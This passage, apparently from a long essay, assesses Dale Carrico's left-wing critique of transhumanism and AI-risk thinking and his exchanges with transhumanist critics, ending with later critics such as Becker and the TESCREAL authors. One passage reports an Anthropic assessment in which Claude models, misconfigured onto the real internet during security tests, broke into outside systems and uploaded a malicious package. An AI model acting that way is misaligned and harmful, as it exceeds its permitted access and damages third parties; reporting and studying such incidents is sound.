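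Carrico made a similar point about "existential risk", meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. In the remarks published by the P2P Foundation, he said this framing diverts public deliberation "down corporate-militarist avenues". His examples were geoengineering, enormous infrastructure projects and centrally coordinated responses, none of which is specific to AI. In *Artificial Intelligence as Alien Intelligence*, he did discuss AI, arguing that technology companies stand to win military contracts for "smarter" software when frightened citizens and officials believe warnings about superintelligence and autonomous weapons.

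His harshest attack on Yudkowsky was also about elites. On 1 January 2016 Carrico published "Robot Cultist Eliezer Yudkowsky's Ugly Celebration of Plutocracy", a line-by-line response to an essay called *Competent Elites*, which he dated to 2008. In that essay Yudkowsky recalled meeting venture capitalists, chief executives and hedge-fund traders, and being surprised that they seemed much smarter than most people and also "happier and more alive". Carrico read this as an endorsement of plutocracy and called its political implications "eventually genocidal". He emphasised that Bostrom and Musk had ties to Yudkowsky and took him seriously. He also said he would like to think that Yudkowsky would no longer write this.

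Yudkowsky had warned readers that his sample was "extremely biased", because he met these people at gatherings whose organisers had chosen to invite him, and he talked to the interesting ones. Carrico quoted a similar caveat and treated it as boasting. A commenter under Yudkowsky's essay made a better objection. Companies choose chief executives partly for their ability to appear smart, so seeming smart in conversation is weak evidence of anything else. The essay is embarrassing in places, but it does not propose that the rich should govern or discuss the dangers of AI. Yudkowsky even says in it that very intelligent people can be expected to make bad mistakes, which is a reason not to let a small group of them decide what happens with superintelligence. Carrico's post gives grounds to suspect that Yudkowsky was too impressed by wealth, but it does not show that his warnings about AI served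 the wealthy.

Part of the political objection is supported by events in 2026 that Lawfare described in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). A June executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare calls the result a licensing system in practice. This resembles the bypassing of public deliberation that Carrico feared. It fits less well with his view that alarm about AI serves corporate interests, since Anthropic had to withdraw its best models.

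Concern about AI has also led to demands for more public control. Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (November 2026) that UN Secretary-General António Guterres had called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight. So far this is only a request, and Carrico might have seen it as another of the centrally coordinated responses he distrusted. But as a technoprogressive, he had wanted legitimate and accountable authorities to regulate new technology, and regulators cannot do this if they treat every warning of serious danger as a pretext. His objection is most useful for testing particular proposals by asking who would get the power to decide and who could overrule them.

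### Does the danger require a godlike machine?

Carrico usually called the singularitarians' superintelligence a "Robot God", and his comparison with divine omniscience makes the whole subject sound like theology. But some people who worry about AI have in mind a much less grand machine that is good at getting results and has the wrong aim. Carrico came closest to discussing this idea in *Artificial Intelligence as Alien Intelligence*, his reply to a New York Times article by the design theorist Benjamin Bratton.

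Bratton had argued that films mislead people into expecting machines with human emotions such as anger and greed. He suggested that people may fear a machine that regards them as irrelevant more than one that wants to kill them. Carrico asked why anyone who had stopped believing in malevolent machines should go on believing in indifferent ones. He imagined a bulldozer swerving off a construction site into a crowded street after its driver was incapacitated. The bulldozer would be dangerous, but crediting it with a mind would not help anyone understand the danger.

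Carrico thought crediting machines with minds also let people avoid blame. For example, he did not accept that mysterious algorithms had caused the financial crash of 2008, because bankers had chosen to use them and regulators had let it happen. He said the same of autonomous weapons: "Every bomb is stupid." He was willing to see governments regulate or even ban such weapons, provided they held responsible the people who design, make, fund and use them. In the April 2016 tweets, he added that false talk of machine intelligence wins sympathy for dangerous objects and belittles the real intelligence of people and other living beings.

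The bulldozer is a poor model for the AI systems that now worry researchers, because those systems can look for ways around obstacles. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their environment was real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment in these cases.

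It helps to describe the models as pursuing a task. This doesn't require supposing that they felt malice, or felt anything, and no godlike powers were involved. A person playing against a chess program predicts its moves by assuming that it is playing to win, and engineers can predict some of a model's behaviour in a similar way. Carrico's point about responsibility still applies, since people trained these models and set up the tests badly. But holding a company responsible includes asking what it should have foreseen, and a company that thinks of its model as a runaway bulldozer will not foresee that it might find its own way into somebody else's network.

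The basic case for AI risk assumes that a system is good at finding ways to reach a result, that the result differs from what people want, and that the system has enough access to do serious damage before anyone stops it. The system doesn't need to know everything or have unlimited power. The religious comparison works better against the early singularitarian hope for an AI that would rescue humanity, and against arguments that assume a sufficiently intelligent system could do anything.

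A takeover or human extinction would require much more capability than the models showed in Anthropic's four cases. Christiano's warning about the next three years is a forecast that could be wrong. To judge it, people have to estimate how capable these systems will become, how soon, and how well developers will be able to correct them. Carrico had said he was not interested in competing predictions, but a government deciding how strictly to regulate AI has to rely on some.

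## How did transhumanists and other readers answer him?

Carrico's lack of interest in competing predictions was one of the first things his readers objected to. They usually did so in the comments on his blog, where transhumanists and former sympathisers argued with him for years.

### Arguments about forecasts

In September 2007 the singularitarian writer Michael Anissimov recommended another blogger's list of four attitudes to technology. People might expect technology to lead to very good outcomes, very bad ones, roughly neutral ones, or extreme ones that could go either way. The blogger thought many transhumanists mixed hope and fear, which is true of the singularitarians who wanted a friendly AI because they feared an unfriendly one.

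Carrico (2007), in *More on Superlativity (The Exchange Continues)*, called all four positions "rather unserious". He said they treated technology as a single thing with a will of its own and left out the people who fund, test, regulate and use it. The blogger replied that the list was only meant to be brief, and that different technologies obviously need separate judgements. But anyone who predicts the state of the world, and can tell better outcomes from worse, is also predicting whether the effects of technology will be good. Since Carrico seemed to reject both utopia and apocalypse, the blogger placed him closest to those who expected neutral outcomes. Carrico answered that a text can mean more than its author intended, which may be true but does not exempt him from making a forecast.

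Anissimov was puzzled that somebody who did not believe in sweeping technological change would identify with a community that did. Carrico replied that he did not identify with transhumanists and that technological change could obviously be sweeping. He called futurists superlative because they neglected nearer problems for an idealised future and identified with that future personally. By this definition, a person can expect extreme outcomes without being superlative, though Carrico seldom allowed that this might be true of singularitarians.

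Anissimov also said that one must either accept that molecular manufacturing is possible or deny it. Carrico granted that it was logically possible and asked, "So what?" He said that countless other outcomes were also possible and that, as a rhetorician, he was more interested in how people argued about this one.

A sympathetic commenter illustrated the thinking Carrico disliked with enthusiasts who proposed to end water shortages by using nanotechnology to cover deserts with solar panels and desalinate the sea. The commenter thought that such a plan would fail its first environmental review, and that access to water was a political and economic problem anyway. An anonymous commenter, apparently the blogger again, replied that political problems may or may not have technological solutions, so people should look at each case. The desert plan supports this reply, because the sympathetic commenter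 found its flaws by looking at its details.

The anonymous commenter asked Carrico for a criticism of singularity predictions that was "about the world itself rather than about people who hold particular beliefs". Singularitarianism would be dangerous if its claims were false, but the commenter wanted to know why they were false. The thread ends a few minutes later. Carrico gave reasons elsewhere, mostly about the nature of intelligence, but in this exchange he had only called singularitarians "just this side of batshit crazy" and told them to worry about "actually-existing malware" instead of imaginary robot gods. That contrast between malware and AI looks odd now that an Anthropic model has uploaded malicious software.

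Another reader, "Utilitarian", pressed him harder that October in comments on *A Superlative Schema*, asking how a health budget should weigh five-year-olds against fifty-year-olds if only the younger group might live for a thousand years. "Utilitarian" wanted to know whether Carrico would reject counting those possible extra years because it lets an uncertain future outweigh the "urgencies of today". The commenter added that if those urgencies include basic science that will take decades to produce results, the advice to attend to them is true but trivial.

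Carrico said he sounded hostile to foresight partly because he had written so much of his analysis in reply to an extreme kind of futurism. He accepted models, imagination and foresight, but he wanted them to grow out of present struggles, to reflect the variety of people affected, and not to serve an end fixed in advance. These conditions are a useful guard against planners with a single vision, but they do not help much with the health budget, because an official who has drawn up several scenarios still has to decide how likely each one is.

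In the same exchange, Carrico made a concession that matters more than he seems to have noticed. He had written that incumbent interests had no power left except the power to destroy the world. "Utilitarian" called that "a pretty relevant power" and pointed to the Soviet Union, whose nuclear arsenal had to be taken seriously even after its economy had failed. Carrico agreed, saying that he worried enormously about loose nuclear weapons and wanted treaties and well-funded international bodies to monitor them. So he had no objection in principle to a centrally coordinated response to a catastrophic danger. He objected in the case of AI because he thought the danger was imaginary, which means his political argument depends on a forecast.

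After Anissimov embraced the three superlatives as goals, Carrico replied that they were either truisms or at odds with real science. Anissimov responded in the comments in August 2009 that treating ageing as an engineering problem could lead to valuable medicine even if nobody ever lived indefinitely. He also said that most gerontologists saw ageing as a mystical and unstoppable force. Carrico called this "utter nonsense" and said medical researchers solve the problems they can. Anissimov had no evidence for his description of gerontologists, but his argument about medicine is a decent answer to Carrico's dilemma. An ambitious aim can direct researchers toward an approach that others have neglected, and then it is neither a truism nor a sign of group membership.

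Anissimov also asked how talk about Friendly AI could help oil companies and military contractors more than ordinary lobbying for deregulation did. Carrico said he had explained this countless times and would not do so again. He had given reasons why powerful people might find singularitarian arguments convenient, but those reasons don't show how much difference the arguments made, which was what Anissimov was asking.

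### Private faith and public politics

Giulio Prisco, the transhumanist who had told Carrico that religious analogies did not trouble him, shared most of Carrico's politics. In the October 2007 comments, he accused Carrico of intolerance toward people who agreed with him about democracy but had unusual ideas about other things. Prisco said he could believe in Santa Claus and the Easter Bunny and still be a worthy activist.

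Carrico answered that he had never denied it. He would object only if believers in Santa wanted schools to teach "Santa Science" instead of Darwin, or published serious policy papers on elf toymaking as the solution to global poverty. So the two men agreed on the principle but disagreed about whether transhumanists kept to it. Carrico had a point, since IEET was a think tank whose members wanted to influence policy. But religious people also propose policies, and others can judge those proposals on the evidence without asking what those people privately hope for.

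Prisco then wrote a "Defense of Superlativity", and IEET published Carrico's reply on 28 November 2007. Carrico complained that Prisco had answered none of his main charges, such as that superlative talk distorts public debate and suits elites. Prisco had instead defended his own hopes as reasonable. Prisco argued that since nothing is supernatural, bodies and minds are machines, which engineers could in principle copy and improve. He believed he was the information in his brain, so he thought a computer might one day run him. He expected uploading by the end of this century or in the next. That would be too late for him, so he had signed up for cryonics because he thought any finite chance was better than none.

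Carrico pointed out that a machine is something somebody devised. Scientists can study an organism without supposing that anyone devised it, and calling a body a machine makes it sound as though a better model must be available. He added that information always exists in some material form, so it is far from clear that a self could "migrate" from a brain to a computer. These objections show that rejecting the supernatural does not commit anyone to believing that uploading is possible, though they leave open whether it is. Prisco's case for cryonics also ignores the price, and the same reasoning would justify buying any remedy with a nonzero chance of working.

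Carrico was less fair about Prisco's motives. He described technological immortalists as people who expected the "imminent arrival" of their techniques, but Prisco expected to die first. He also quoted Prisco as saying this belief "makes me happy", and commented, "Honesty, at last!" In the full sentence, which Carrico had reproduced earlier in the same reply, Prisco said he was happy for his grandchildren.

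Lincoln Cannon, a Mormon transhumanist, conceded more to Carrico. In *Non-Superlative Religious Ideologies* (2009), he agreed that superlativity was nonsensical and harmful but denied that transhumanism depended on it. He noted that some theologies have gods who are still progressing, so criticisms of absolute perfection do not apply to them. Similarly, a transhumanist might hope for far greater powers without expecting unlimited ones.

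Cannon understood Carrico to mean that transhumanism without superlativity would be only technoprogressive politics. Cannon thought it would also retain a myth and an aesthetic that could move people who would otherwise do nothing. He bet that something like transhumanism or Mormonism would outlast any ideology of "eloquent moderation". In an earlier exchange, Cannon had said he did not share Carrico's "faith in human finitude", and Carrico (2008) had replied that he certainly believed in people's encounters with the novel, the ineffable and the sublime.

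Cannon's defence is effective against the comparison with an all-powerful God. But he also wrote that some ideologies are powerful because of the features Carrico considered cult-like. Carrico would have agreed, and this power was what worried him.

### "Robot Cult" and the uses of ridicule

"Utilitarian" had also warned Carrico about his favourite insult, calling people cultists. The commenter argued that someone could believe strong AI, meaning AI with general abilities like a human's, was possible, likely within the century and extremely important for humanity without showing any sign of belonging to a cult. Carrico answered most of this commenter's other points but not this one. It was a good point in 2007 and is stronger now that pioneers of AI research hold similar views.

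A commenter called jimf tried to sharpen the cult comparison by quoting Kramer and Alstad's book *The Guru Papers*, which describes how a guru whose popularity is fading may start to predict disaster for everyone outside the group. Nick Tarleton called the analogy weak because singularitarians expected an unfriendly AI to kill everyone and a friendly one to help everyone, so membership brought no special protection. In 2009, Anissimov admitted that he had seen Yudkowsky as a guru at 17, but said that he had since met him, now regarded him as a normal human being, and openly disagreed with him.

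A blogger at The New Atlantis, a journal known for conservative criticism of biotechnology, called one of Carrico's rants "classic and pretty much spot-on". In it, Carrico had written that almost everybody would like to live in paradise, but few people were idiotic enough to think it would appear if they clapped louder. The blogger still thought it was a mistake to call transhumanists "Robot Cultists". In the blogger's view, transhumanists cared more about biological enhancement than about robots, the cult comparison was mostly wrong, and repeating the phrase made Carrico sound as insular as his targets.

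A commenter there defended the phrase, arguing that most transhumanists relied on superhuman AI to achieve everything else, from reviving frozen bodies to uploading. A cryonicist named Potts objected that he didn't rely on it and considered AI a delusion. According to the first commenter, Wikipedia credited Potts with coining the word "singularitarian", so the movement evidently tolerated some dissent. But the commenter also quoted Mike Darwin, another cryonicist, who wrote in 2011 that cryonics organisations had purged people who would not go along with a utopian view of the future, partly because that view brought in customers. Darwin's complaint supports Carrico's charges of conformity and salesmanship better than the name "Robot Cult" does.

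Carrico defended his use of ridicule on principle: "Ridicule is a perfectly appropriate response to the ridiculous." But when a commenter in 2009 accused Yudkowsky's admirers of "cognitive deficits", Carrico objected that this disguised a moral judgement as a medical one and was careless about people with unusual minds. He said he much preferred "simple good old fashioned abuse". He was not strict about this distinction, as the post above that comment had called futurist beliefs "batshit crazy".

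In the 2007 comments, Carrico described another way to read opponents. He said he taught his students "inhabited critique", in which they work out what makes other people agree with a view before they reject it, and that this was often a revelation for them.

His shortest attacks were the "Futurological Brickbats", a series of aphorisms numbered with Roman numerals. In the comments under *You Need A Singularity Like You Need A Black Hole In Your Head* (Carrico, 2014), he quoted nine of them, all more or less about AI. One reads, "The Turing Test only tests us," and another, "The singularity happens when we are all reduced to artificial imbecillence by autocorrect."

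Carrico's jokes contain an argument about the Turing test, which a machine passes if people cannot tell its conversation from a person's. He thought a machine might pass because people had become duller. This is a reasonable objection to judging intelligence by conversation, but it does not apply to tests with checkable answers, such as mathematical proofs, because whether a proof is correct does not depend on its readers' standards.

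Carrico was responding to a reader who had told him, "Dale, you've just failed the Turing Test," and linked to an article in H+ Magazine, a transhumanist publication. The article accused other critics of the singularity of "quasi-religious dismissals" and predicted that they would look very silly in the coming years. Another commenter compared this to a playground retort. Calling doubters religious is no better an argument than calling believers religious, but the article was right that AI was making clear progress. The commenter presumed that its author was a blogger called "Singularity Utopia", who had proposed making it a crime to deny that the singularity would arrive by 2045 and create utopia. Carrico's extreme cases were real, but the magazine's editor had put a disclaimer on the article.

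The harm done by this abuse is clearest in Carrico's answer to a reader called Mitchell. Mitchell thought the futurists were broadly right about what technology could do, but the culture around them was prone to derangement. He called Carrico "the most helpful opponent transhumanism has ever had" and suggested a slogan to sum up the critique, "You cannot escape finitude, error, or politics." Carrico asked whether Mitchell belonged to a conservative wing of transhumanism that wanted a "go-slow approach to the techno-godhood project".

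### Who took up the critique?

Carrico found firmer support at the P2P Foundation, which shared his enthusiasm for peer-to-peer production and reprinted his summary of his argument as a "necessary critique". In that summary he gave another reason to watch marginal groups. He wrote that most of the reactionary movements that had threatened modern societies began as small subcultures of "cocksure white boys" who thought they held the keys to history. But a great many small subcultures never gain influence, so this pattern is not enough to identify which ones to watch.

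Beyond such allies, Carrico's influence is hard to trace because other people reached similar conclusions independently. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, the religion scholar Geraci (2010) compared books by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil with ancient Jewish and Christian writings such as the Book of Revelation. In both he found people who felt alienated from a flawed world, expected an inevitable transformation soon, and hoped to live forever in purified bodies, which for Moravec and Kurzweil would be digital. The article does not cite Carrico, but it does cite Katherine Hayles and Jaron Lanier, whom Carrico had used against Prisco, and David Noble's 1997 book *The Religion of Technology*. Geraci and Carrico could easily have arrived at the same comparison by reading the same books.

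Geraci also gave evidence of contact between futurists and elites, which Carrico's claims about elites had lacked. Congress invited Kurzweil to speak in favour of a nanotechnology bill that became law in 2003, and a congressional committee's report discussed the singularity in 2007. Google helped to fund Singularity University, on a NASA campus, where more than 1,200 people applied for the first 40 graduate places. Geraci also credited Kurzweil and other advocates with a doubling of federal nanotechnology spending, but that influence is harder to show. The engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* published a special report on the singularity in 2008, but most of its contributors thought the singularity was far off or impossible.

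His comparison with Japan is a useful check on the whole approach, because religion there shaped how people received robots that really existed. Shinto priests sometimes performed rituals when factories installed their first industrial robots, and workers brought the machines flowers.

In *More Everything Forever*, Adam Becker (2025) attacks Silicon Valley's hopes of escaping death, building superhuman AI and growing without limit, which correspond closely to Carrico's three superlatives. *The penalty of Adams*, a hostile review by Ćirković (2026), quotes Becker's view that humanity's greatest problems are "social problems, requiring social solutions". Carrico had told Anissimov much the same in 2007, though the similarity does not establish that Becker learned it from him. Ćirković never mentions Carrico, and presents this kind of hostility as a new wave that has replaced the older bioconservative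 one, although Carrico had been criticising transhumanism from the left for two decades.

Ćirković's main objection to Becker's remark is that laws and institutions are a kind of technology, so the contrast between social and technological solutions is false. This objection would not have troubled Carrico, who defined technology just as broadly and had told Anissimov that technical problem-solving was always political.

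Timnit Gebru and Émile P. Torres gave the newer criticism its best-known name, TESCREAL. DAIR, Gebru's research institute, explains in *TESCREAL* that the acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism (an early form of transhumanism), singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalist ideology, effective altruism and longtermism. Their paper, which DAIR introduces in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, traces the pursuit of artificial general intelligence to these movements and to eugenics. Carrico had also accused transhumanists of eugenics, but whether Gebru and Torres drew on him is an open question. Their critique also covers effective altruism and longtermism, which were not yet the names of movements when he drew up his schema in 2007.
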